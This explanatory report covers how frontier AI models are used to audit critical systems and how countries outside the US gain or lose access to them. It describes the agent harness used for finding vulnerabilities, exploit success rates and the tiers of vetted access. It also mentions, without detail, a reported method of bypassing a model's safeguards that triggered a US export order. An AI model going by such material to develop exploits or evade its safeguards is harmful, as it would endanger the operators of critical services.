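# Auditing critical systems outside the United States without privileged access to frontier AI models

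## What is a security audit, and what do frontier models add?

A security audit is the work of systematically finding, confirming and repairing weaknesses in a computer system. Governments, banks and hospitals have paid specialists to do this for decades. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, began to change this work in April 2026, when the US company Anthropic announced one that could find serious flaws in widely used software largely on its own. Anthropic offered it only to organisations it had picked, and now vets applicants for the most sensitive uses together with the US government. Its competitor OpenAI also runs a selective scheme. Other countries may therefore not get the best tool for checking their power, banking, health and government systems.

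Critical systems are computer systems whose failure would disrupt an essential service such as power, water, health care, payments or government. They are awkward to audit. Industrial equipment can react badly to unexpected traffic or commands (Sabin, 2026, *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*), so even a failed attack can interrupt the service, and testing carries some of the same risk.

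The WannaCry attack on English hospitals illustrates the remaining terms. In May 2017 a program called WannaCry spread through computers of the National Health Service (NHS), locked their files and demanded payment. It got in through a vulnerability in Windows, a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what the system should forbid. The attackers had an exploit, a working method of using the flaw, because one had leaked from the US National Security Agency, as IBTimes UK reported. Until Microsoft learned of the flaw, it was a zero-day, a vulnerability that has no patch because the software's maintainers are unaware of it. The attack did not depend on a zero-day, because a patch, an update that removes the flaw, had been available since mid-March, according to Out-Law News (2017). The National Audit Office, which scrutinises British public spending, found that the health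 service's IT body had sent out critical alerts in March and April telling organisations to patch, but many had not done so. The attack affected 81 of 236 NHS trusts, and HFMA's *Cyber attack hit more than a third of trusts* gives an official estimate of about 19,000 cancelled appointments.

### How auditors work without AI

The glossary of the US standards institute, NIST, defines a *vulnerability assessment* as a systematic examination that identifies security deficiencies and confirms, after repairs, that the protective measures are adequate. Auditors have four main ways to do this.

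- An inventory lists every machine and program an organisation runs, and the cyber security agencies of five English-speaking countries, whose advice Rowe, in *NCSC on cyber threat landscape*, summarised, tell defenders to make sure they have identified all of them.
- In code review, specialists read a program's source code and look for mistakes.
- Fuzzing feeds a program huge amounts of malformed input and records what makes it crash.
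- A penetration test, or pentest, is an authorised attempt to get into a system, which NCSC's *Advent Glossary* (2018), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes as a way to find weaknesses so that someone can fix them.

Code review and penetration testing depend on experts, who are scarce. Fuzzing needs fewer of them and runs continuously, but it catches only the flaws that its inputs trigger.

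### What an AI agent changes

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools and act on the results. The harness is the software around the model that gives it code, tools and steps to follow, and checks its results. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the simple harness that Anthropic uses. The researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated environment with no internet connection and give the model about a paragraph of instructions that amount to a request to find a vulnerability. The agent reads the code and forms a hypothesis about where it might fail. Then it runs the program to test the hypothesis, adding debugging code where that helps, and either drops the idea or pursues it. It repeats these steps until it reports that it found nothing or writes up a flaw with steps for reproducing it.

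A large program has too many files to examine in one pass, so the model first rates each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain something interesting. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that handles data from the internet or checks users' logins might get a 5. Many copies of the agent then work in parallel, each on a different file, starting with the highest-rated. Otherwise, they would report the same flaw hundreds of times. A new agent then reads each report and judges whether the flaw is real and matters. Human specialists check the most severe flaws before anyone contacts the maintainers.

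FFmpeg, a library that a great many services use to process video, is the clearest example of what frontier models can find that fuzzing misses. Researchers had fuzzed it heavily and written whole papers on how to do so, yet Mythos Preview found a flaw in a line of code that automated tools had executed five million times. The mistake dated from 2003, and a rewrite in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. It does harm only when a video frame has a property that real video never has, so random input was very unlikely to expose it, but a reader who compares two parts of the code can see that they are inconsistent.

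How far an auditor can trust a model's output depends on the kind of flaw. Errors in how a program handles memory are easy to confirm, because a standard tool detects them while the program runs. When Carlini and colleagues sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 such reports from an older model, every one was genuine. Other flaws have no equivalent check. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies AI models, used several models to search its own cloud platform for flaws. Giving a model just the source code produced the most findings rated "high" or "critical", but many were less serious than rated or impossible to exploit in practice. AISI's most experienced engineers had to sort them, so the method that looked easiest to start took the most human time. Running an agent in a test copy of the platform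 worked better. One model found a five-step route by which an ordinary user could reach other people's data, for less than £150 in usage fees.

An auditor has to budget for the whole search, because the price of a single successful run can mislead. Carlini and colleagues put the run that found their best-known flaw, in the operating system OpenBSD, at under $50, but added that this number makes sense only in hindsight, since nobody knows in advance which run will succeed. The whole search took about a thousand runs, cost just under $20,000, and also produced several dozen other findings.

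### What Anthropic reported in April 2026

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of 7 April, reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found "thousands" of zero-days, many of them critical, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave three examples, all patched by then. The OpenBSD flaw was 27 years old and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running the system. The FFmpeg flaw had been a vulnerability for 16 years. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine. The three examples differ considerably in seriousness. Carlini and colleagues thought the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to turn into a working exploit, and the OpenBSD flaw lets an attacker crash machines but not take control of them.

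Mythos Preview improved most over Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, in exploitation. Opus 4.6 turned flaws it had found in Firefox into a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times with the same flaws. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had one the next morning. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to write exploits. The ability came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, which is a reason to expect it from other developers' models as well.

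Over 99% of the flaws had no patch at the time, so Anthropic withheld the details. It follows coordinated disclosure, which means telling maintainers privately and publishing only after a patch or an agreed delay. It released digital fingerprints of some unpublished findings so that it can later prove it had them in April. Outside specialists had reviewed 198 reports by hand. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and came within one level in 98%. Anthropic projected from this that there would be more than a thousand further critical flaws if the pattern held. The projection may be somewhat too high, because Anthropic sends the most severe reports to human reviewers first, so the 198 are probably not a typical sample. The company said it had no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available, and gave it to the partners in Project Glasswing and some other organisations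 that maintain important software.

As of December 2026, the best public models include OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI rates it "Critical", a level the company defines partly by the ability to develop working zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human intervention. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that the model broke into AISI's hardest simulated company network in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168, though its safeguards were off and the test had a misconfiguration.

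### Auditing a system and evaluating a model

That last result comes from a model evaluation, which tests what an AI model can do. It doesn't show whether any real hospital or power company is secure, though people often confuse the two. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI used a cyber range, a simulated network built for the purpose, and switched the safeguards off to measure ability. It noted that the results do not reflect how the model performs in public use. Results also depend heavily on the target. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the evaluation company Irregular found that the slightly older GPT-6 Astra could consistently exploit serious flaws across a range of targets, but recorded no successful attack on a fully hardened one.

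A security audit examines a system, and the model is only one of the tools. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a British audit in which teams from nine government organisations met weekly for a month and used frontier models to search the government's own published code. They made 407 findings and spent £13,000 on usage fees. Some of the weaknesses were already known and covered by other protections, while others were new. The teams repaired all the critical ones. One team passed each codebase through six agents in sequence, each challenging the one before, and a person then checked every line of the output. Another ran conventional scanners first and gave the model the results as leads. The centre warned that a model can do well on benchmarks and still be little help in finding and repairing real flaws.

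Some work both audits software and tests a model's ability, which probably explains part of the confusion between the two. Carlini and colleagues chose to hunt for zero-days partly because this is a good test of ability, since a model cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody knew about. The maintainers also get a report they can act on. AISI's search of its own platform likewise served to compare models.

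Model evaluations and security audits have different requirements, however. A closed model is one that people can use only through its developer's service or an authorised cloud, so an evaluator needs the developer's cooperation to test it without safeguards. An auditor needs the source code or a safe copy of the system, permission to test it, and people who can fix the problems the auditor finds. A country can have all of these at home. It may therefore be able to audit its own water utilities even if it cannot evaluate a foreign model. A country with a good evaluation institute still needs those audits.

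### Three kinds of access

What an auditor can do with a model also depends on the terms of access. Most people use **public models with safeguards**, meaning training and filters that make a model refuse or limit dangerous requests. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* stated that all users may search their own source code for vulnerabilities with its generally available models, but that the filters may interrupt other security work, such as checking whether an exploit works. An auditor can therefore get a list of suspected flaws but be refused when asking for proof, which the confirming step of the audit loop requires. Filters have also become stricter. OpenAI reported that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help in its tests, up from 59% for an earlier model, and that accounts it considers higher risk face a broader set of refusals.

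**Privileged access** removes some of these limits for users whom the developer approves. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described the result as a new centre of power, in which AI companies help decide which defenders can use the most advanced capabilities. Under the current terms of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* there are three tiers:

| Tier | Work it permits | Who can apply |
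|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development | Organisations, up to 75 users |
| Specialized Access | High-risk testing of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations, up to 25 users, after a review with the US government |

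Anthropic considers the lowest tier enough for most operators of critical infrastructure, but a foreign government would still have reasons to hesitate. When Anthropic reviews an application, it weighs the organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel the organisation to hand over access. It normally requires data retention, so an American supplier may hold a record of what an auditor asked about a national system. It can also restrict or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

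The remaining route is **downloadable weights**. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, and anyone with suitable hardware can run it. The Decoder explained that monitoring, filters and limits on users depend on control over access, so they do not reliably carry over to these models. Open-weight models are attractive for audits because no supplier can refuse a request or cut off the service, and the code being audited can stay on site. Attackers can also use them without a supplier's control. Auditors who rely on these models must accept a lag behind closed models, which AISI estimated in July 2026 at four to seven months for cyber tasks.

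Experts disagree about whether a country can manage with public and downloadable models. Some argue that countries without privileged access cannot see their own weaknesses, because the strongest models find flaws that decades of review and testing missed, and an attacker with a comparable model may find them first. Others argue that tools anyone can already buy or download find most of those weaknesses, and that the real shortage is of people to run the search, check the results and make the repairs. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) give some support to both views in *Sovereign by necessity?*. They argue that dependence on foreign-controlled models is a serious security exposure if frontier AI becomes important to defence, but grant that basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions.

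## Who outside the United States has been given access?

American organisations have repeatedly received Anthropic's strongest security models before anyone abroad. Britain's AISI and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, have both used one of these models, Mythos, but each has had to wait for a version that selected Americans already had. Since October 2026, security teams in other countries have been able to apply for Mythos. The US government formally joins the review only for the most sensitive work.

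A country can have access through a public agency, an operator or a software vendor, and each can use it differently. A public agency such as ENISA can test a model and advise others, but it doesn't run power stations or hospitals. An operator, such as a bank or a water company, can use the model on its own systems. A software vendor can use it to repair a product that operators in many countries use. A country's cyber agency may have a model that its utilities lack, or the reverse.

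### Project Glasswing started with American companies

Anthropic chose the first users of Mythos Preview, and on 7 April 2026 it named eleven of them as launch partners for Project Glasswing, all with headquarters in the United States. They were operators of the largest software and cloud platforms (Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services), makers of chips or network equipment (NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom), security vendors (CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks), the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, and one bank, JPMorganChase. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, which it did not name, so that they could search their own code and open-source programs.

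Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, so members could start searching without paying. After that, the price would be $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $125 per million tokens of output. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Foreign users of the partners' products could benefit from the repairs, but a foreign ministry or utility outside the project could not use the model on its own systems.

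Organisations spent the next two months lobbying for access, Axios reported. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries, after several weeks of work with existing partners, software maintainers and the US government. The expansion added more power, water, health care, communications and hardware organisations, and many of the new members were vendors. By then, the original members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

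The announcement did not name the new members or their countries, but it described how Anthropic chose them. A successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic, and for most members Anthropic estimated that it could affect more than 100 million people. That test suits a vendor whose product is used worldwide, but a power company in a country of ten million people would struggle to pass it, even as the only supplier there. However, Anthropic did not present the figure as a fixed threshold, and said it intended to expand to many more places.

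### The US government becomes a gatekeeper

Anthropic did not control its own access list for long. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that on 9 June the company launched Mythos 5 for organisations that already had Mythos Preview and said it would deploy the model in collaboration with the US government. Three days later, the White House ordered a ban on its use by foreign nationals, so Anthropic switched the model off for everyone, a disruption described in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). DW reported that the government allowed Anthropic to restore the model later in June, but only to a set of US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure.

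CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported in July, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the administration was now deciding which companies and other bodies could use the newest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves. A White House official replied that the White House does not approve private companies' releases. These accounts can both be true, because the administration can decide who gets access without formal approval if companies comply with its requests. OpenAI had already agreed to release GPT-5.6 in stages after the White House asked it to delay a broad launch, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

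Allied governments also had little way of knowing what tests a model had to pass before they could get it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that in the summer the White House completed a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models, but planned to share the details only with participating companies.

### Britain

British banks were among the first foreign operators to hear that they would get Mythos. In April, Pip White, Anthropic's head for the UK, Ireland and northern Europe, said that the company would release it to financial institutions there within a week, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). Anthropic's later announcements about Glasswing do not confirm the release, so White's statement is evidence that Anthropic planned to give British banks access, but not that they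 received it.

AISI's access is much better documented. Leading developers had long voluntarily let the institute test models before release. The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) records that it was testing Mythos 5 in July. About two months later, the EU confirmed that ENISA had the same model.

Then Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI. Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release testing, and cites a Financial Times report that similar American organisations did get the model. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners in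 the US and abroad.

Later in the month, it emerged that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) traced the story to Politico and noted that a British official had confirmed it to Bloomberg. A senior US official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models, and described this order of testing as the policy for every new frontier model. If so, the policy was either recent or loosely applied, because AISI had tested Anthropic's earlier models before their release. The report came two days after both companies launched new models, which *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) listed as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

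The administration seems to have dropped the request within weeks. On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give the British government early access. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (Straits Times, 2026) relayed the news and said that President Trump's representatives and the two companies had not immediately commented. AISI later tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off, which is consistent with the report but doesn't show that the institute has regained early access to every new model.

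Before the reversal, *Britain can't ban its way to AI power* (Dacombe, 2026) described AISI's access as a system of patronage that depended on the goodwill of American companies and, officials suspected, of the US government. Events in the weeks that followed support this description, because decisions made in the United States determined when Britain could test, even though it has one of the strongest testing institutes in the world.

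### The European Union

As of 19 May, Anthropic had not given the EU access to Mythos, although the Pentagon and major American banks had early access, according to *Locked Out of Claude Mythos, EU Turns to ChatGPT 5.5* (Chandler, 2026). Anthropic had also turned down a meeting about the model's cyber risks with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* described growing pressure on Anthropic to give EU institutions access.

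On 7 May, OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber under its programme for vetted defenders, described in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026). *OpenAI plans to give EU access to latest ChatGPT model* (Newman and Figueiredo, 2026) reported that four days later the company said it planned to offer this model and the ordinary GPT-5.5 to the European Commission's AI Office. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who led the talks for OpenAI, said the company had also started contacting EU member states, with the aim of protecting Europe's institutions and utilities.

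Raconteur's *Anthropic denies EU access to Mythos so OpenAI rides to the rescue* reported that dozens of companies used GPT-5.5, including Deutsche Telekom, Telefónica and the Spanish bank BBVA. Raconteur concluded from AISI's test results for the model that European institutions could now protect themselves as well as they could have with Mythos. The results support only part of that claim, because they measure the model's ability, and protection also depends on how many institutions can use it and how much security work its safeguards allow.

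ENISA waited longer for Mythos than early reports suggested. The Financial Times reported around 2 June that ENISA and NATO had received access as part of the Glasswing expansion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). ENISA apparently had only a promise of access at that point. Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reported on 10 September that Anthropic had agreed three months earlier to provide Mythos 5, but that the agency had only just become able to use it.

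Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, confirmed the same day that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 and credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic". The agency already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). So the EU's main cyber agency had a strong model once OpenAI gave it access, but it had no say in when it would get Anthropic's. ENISA received Mythos 5 after five months of negotiations, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026), and by then Mythos 5.1 had been out for nine days.

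ENISA did not get version 5.1 in September. In October, Anthropic moved Glasswing members to a new programme that includes 5.1, so ENISA may have received it since, if Anthropic counts the agency as a member. ENISA's access does not extend to power companies or hospitals in EU member states, which have to apply for themselves.

### Asia, Africa and Latin America

Much less is known about the rest of the world. Anthropic did not name the 15 or more countries in its June expansion, so it is unclear from the announcement whether an agency, bank or utility in India, Japan, South Korea or any country in Africa or Latin America was included. Some organisations in these countries may have access through Glasswing, but no government there can cite the announcement as proof that its own systems are covered.

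The United Arab Emirates was outside the favoured group in September. Customers there could pay for Fable 5.1, the public model Anthropic sells alongside Mythos, because the country is on Anthropic's list of supported markets. Mythos 5.1 was available only to US organisations, according to the technology site tbreak.

Some foreign defenders could also use Mythos through an intermediary. In August, Thailand's computer emergency response team, ThaiCERT, reported in *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) that Anthropic was making Mythos 5's security abilities available through its cybersecurity partners' products. An operator that bought one of these products could get some of the model's benefit without a place in Glasswing, but what it could examine would depend on the product. ThaiCERT also mentioned $35 million in usage credits to help open-source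 developers repair flaws.

### What a foreign organisation can apply for in December 2026

The Cyber Verification Program has considerably changed who can get access since the summer. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the current model as available to vetted organisations, and the programme includes it in all three tiers. Anthropic does not list eligible countries in its instructions for applicants, but it evidently expects some applicants from abroad, because the accreditations it accepts from testing firms include CHECK, a British government scheme.

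How hard it is to get access depends on the kind of organisation and the work. The table below applies the requirements in Anthropic's instructions to four typical cases.

| Applicant | Likely tier | Main evidence | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, utility or software vendor checking its own systems | Defense Access | Proof of identity and a description of its security work | Two days |
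| Government team that carries out test attacks | Red Team Access | Its lead and size, advance permission for each test, and proof of skill | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Security firm testing clients' systems | Red Team Access, plus approval for client work | An accreditation, a recent credit for finding a flaw, or similar proof | Two weeks, currently longer, then about one week |
| Team attacking power grids or interbank transfer systems as a test | Specialized Access | Authority to test such systems, and a list of the work the middle tier blocks | None, as the US government takes part |

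A utility abroad can therefore expect an answer within days if it applies for access for ordinary defensive work, whereas in April it needed an invitation. Members of Glasswing move into the top tier without a new review for current models, so the organisations Anthropic picked in the spring keep an advantage over later applicants. Anthropic says it is working with the US government to make more organisations eligible, in the US and internationally.

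The rules may make access harder for some public bodies. Anthropic is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they might pass on or repurpose the model's abilities. Several countries house their cyber defence agency inside an intelligence service, including Britain, whose NCSC is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. The upper two tiers also require background checks and devices that the organisation controls, which a large bank will have but a poorly funded ministry may not.

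An approved security firm can partly make up for a client's lack of access through what Anthropic calls a managed service. The firm's staff run the model on the client's systems and give the client only finished results that they have checked. This could suit a small country with no offensive testing team. However, the client never prompts the model, so it learns less about how to repeat the audit. It also has to trust an outside firm with what may be a list of its worst weaknesses.

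Most users can get the underlying model without vetting, because Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards. Vetting therefore gets a foreign auditor fewer refusals but not a more intelligent system. Fewer refusals matter most when the auditor needs to confirm that a flaw is exploitable. Cost has also become less of an obstacle. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of the price Anthropic set for Mythos Preview.

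### The case for and against restricting access

Anthropic's main argument is that giving the model first to those who maintain the most widely used software lets them fix flaws before attackers can find the same flaws with a similar model. In June, the company expected other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. It also said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release.

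Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public a week later, with safeguards, which suggests that the obstacle was smaller than it had sounded. Dianne Penn, who manages research products at the company, acknowledged that the safeguards might lead Fable 5 to refuse some legitimate security work by defenders.

Anthropic and the White House also made arguments based on national interest. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it wrote that the US and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI. The White House later justified the hold on AISI's testing by the need to secure American systems first. Anthropic's wording grouped allies with the US, while the September request made a close ally wait.

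OpenAI argued for wider access, "democratizing" defensive tools among trusted users, which also won it European customers while its competitor was limiting access. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, warned that restricting the best American models would undercut the president's own strategy for winning the AI race. In Britain, the exclusion of AISI raised fears that US developers were being protectionist. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argued that outside evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated, because they help developers find security problems in the models.

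The timing argument is a good reason to start with vendors, because one repair to Windows or Linux can protect hospitals in a hundred countries if they install it. The argument is a weaker reason to exclude vetted operators and agencies abroad, because no vendor will search a country's own payment software or a particular hospital's network setup. If attackers will have similar models within a year, the people who run those systems need the head start too. Anthropic itself wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need the most advanced tools.

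The American argument for going first has a different weakness, which is that it applies whether or not the foreign user is trustworthy. A country therefore cannot overcome it by improving its security or vetting. AISI had already earned enough trust to test models before their release, and it still had to wait.

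## Can access be taken away?

A foreign organisation can lose access to a model it already uses, as the worldwide suspension of Mythos 5 in June 2026 showed. The US order that caused the suspension also covered Fable 5, the version open to the public. The Commerce Department lifted the order after 18 days, but lawyers disagree about whether the department had the power to issue it. An auditor can also lose a model for reasons unrelated to export law.

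### The order of 12 June and its reversal

The order reached Anthropic by letter at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company needed a licence to provide the two models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The reported trigger was a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards that Anthropic considered minor.

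Anthropic's older models remained available, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Some of the roughly 200 organisations in Project Glasswing also kept Mythos Preview, which the order did not mention by name. ENISA had been invited to join the project but learned that week that it could no longer have access, according to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*. Anthropic did not explain how it decided who could keep access.

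Two weeks later Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It let approved organisations and their foreign staff, as well as Anthropic's foreign employees, use Mythos 5 without a licence. All the approved organisations were American, so a French hospital still could not use the model, although a French engineer at an approved company could use it again. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", and Fable 5 remained unavailable.

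On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 was back only for the approved US organisations, and the company was still coordinating with the government about partners abroad. Ending the licence requirement did not by itself give foreign defenders access to the stronger model, and ENISA had to wait for it until September.

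To get the models back, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, so foreign auditors got back a model that refused them more often. Anthropic also promised the US government expanded early access to new models and their safeguards, and computing power for testing and research.

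The department withdrew the licence requirement, so none of the conditions from the June letter remain in December 2026. Applicants for Mythos still have to pass Anthropic's vetting.

### How an export rule reached an online service

The Export Administration Regulations control the export of American goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, administers them under a 2018 law. A new control normally goes through public rulemaking, but the bureau can skip this by confidentially notifying a single company, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for certain exports.

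Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly to makers of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The June letter covered every foreigner in the world. One of its legal grounds was a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) pointed out that nobody had used that rule before to require a licence for all countries and all purposes.

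The order reached people inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule. A company that releases controlled technology or source code to someone in the country who is not a US citizen or permanent resident is treated as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule makes sense for an engineer who takes home a secret design, but it is much less obvious that it applies to a customer who types a question and gets an answer.

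Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three things the government might control:

- **The model's weights** fit export law best. But they never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model online, so controlling them would not affect ordinary users.
- **The outputs** might count as technology if they contain information needed to develop a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks.
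- **Any use of the running model** is the hardest to fit, because export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American online software.

The bureau itself had said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use is not an export, and all three were still on its website in June. The House of Representatives had also passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that the law did not already cover it. The bill was still pending when Mayer Brown wrote at the end of June.

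Commerce's best defence is probably that anyone who can use a model can extract some of its technology through distillation, in which a competitor collects the model's answers in bulk and trains its own model on them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies that it would be odd to treat this possibility more strictly than the equivalent risk with ordinary software. A skilled person can laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the deemed export rule explicitly excludes that version. Rozenshtein finds the legal framework at least plausible on its face, although he thinks a ban on all foreign use would need proof that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate.

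The legal argument gave foreign users little practical help. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, but the order lasted only another week, less time than most lawsuits take. Anthropic negotiated rather than going to court. Its customers abroad had no part in those talks and could not tell what would end the ban. Congress apparently could not tell either. In the Office of Representative Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members asked which criteria the department would use to restore access and who in the administration would decide.

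### Was it a kill switch?

French politicians from across the spectrum treated the order as proof that Washington could turn off Europe's technology. Philippe Latombe, a member of parliament who had already challenged an EU-US data agreement in court, called it a clear case of a "kill switch". Bruno Retailleau, a likely presidential candidate, warned that a country that depends on others for technology can lose access to it overnight.

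The law professor Théodore Christakis thinks they misread the episode. In *The Anthropic episode*, he points out that Americans lost the models too, and that officials had reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 for all users. When the company refused, the government needed a legal tool it could use immediately. Export control was the strongest one available, and it distinguishes between Americans and foreigners because it gives the government no obvious power over what Americans do at home. In IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, an unnamed White House official gave a similar account, calling export controls "a last resort". Christakis still criticises the order because it took a defensive tool from allied hospitals and banks and did not address American criminals.

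He is probably right about 12 June. A government trying to hurt Europe would not normally start by asking for a shutdown at home. His argument is weaker for 26 June, when the administration could choose who got Mythos 5 back and approved only American organisations. Washington was putting American defenders first, as it did with its September request about AISI, but this is far less hostile than attacking European ones.

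The next order could also affect only foreigners. During the ban, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect users' citizenship and nationality, which HSF Kramer interprets as an attempt to comply. If the company becomes able to separate users by nationality, it will no longer have to cut off Americans as well. That would remove some of the pressure to end a ban quickly. According to Rozenshtein, the government wanted a fast settlement in June partly because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry.

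The two readings imply different risks for a foreign defender. If Latombe is right, the danger grows with political tension, and a government in a dispute with Washington could lose Anthropic's and OpenAI's models at the same time. A second American supplier would then offer little protection. If Christakis is right, everyone can lose access to a model because somebody finds a weakness in its safeguards, even in countries on good terms with Washington. But the disruption is more likely to be limited to one supplier. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 remained available throughout June, so an auditor with accounts at both companies could have continued with a somewhat weaker tool. A model already running on the country's own machines would help in either case.

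The harm from an interruption depends on the work. A planned review of a tax agency's code can wait three weeks, but a hospital may need to know today whether attackers can exploit a flaw in its network. Auditors can limit the damage by keeping the harness, the instructions and all intermediate findings on their own systems, so that another model can take over a half-finished search. Christakis warns against giving up American models altogether to avoid a sudden loss of access, because European defenders would then be certain to lose one of their best tools. That seems right as long as the organisation has tested a fallback.

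### Other ways access can end

**Government approval of customers** mostly affects new models. OpenAI began its staged release of GPT-5.6 on the day of Lutnick's second letter, having shared the names of the first partners with the government. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary review of up to 30 days before release, and stated that it created no licensing requirement. HSF Kramer doubts that the review is truly voluntary, because a company that declines now knows that export controls may follow. A foreign user in this situation keeps the old model but has to wait for its successor, and the delay matters more the faster attackers' tools improve.

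**A developer can end access under its own terms**, without government involvement, if a user breaches its policies. It can also make a model less useful by tightening the filters or limiting use. For the first week after Fable 5 returned, subscribers on several plans could use only half of their weekly allowance on it, and after that they had to pay for usage separately.

**A shortage of computing power** would probably slow service, lower usage limits or raise prices before it cut off access completely. Woodward and Rogoyski describe shortages of AI chips and memory, and growing resistance to the data centres that would relieve them. In one survey of Americans, opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points in four months. A security audit can involve hundreds or thousands of runs, so a tighter limit that a casual chatbot user may hardly notice could stretch an audit from days to months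 or force the auditor to skip less promising files.

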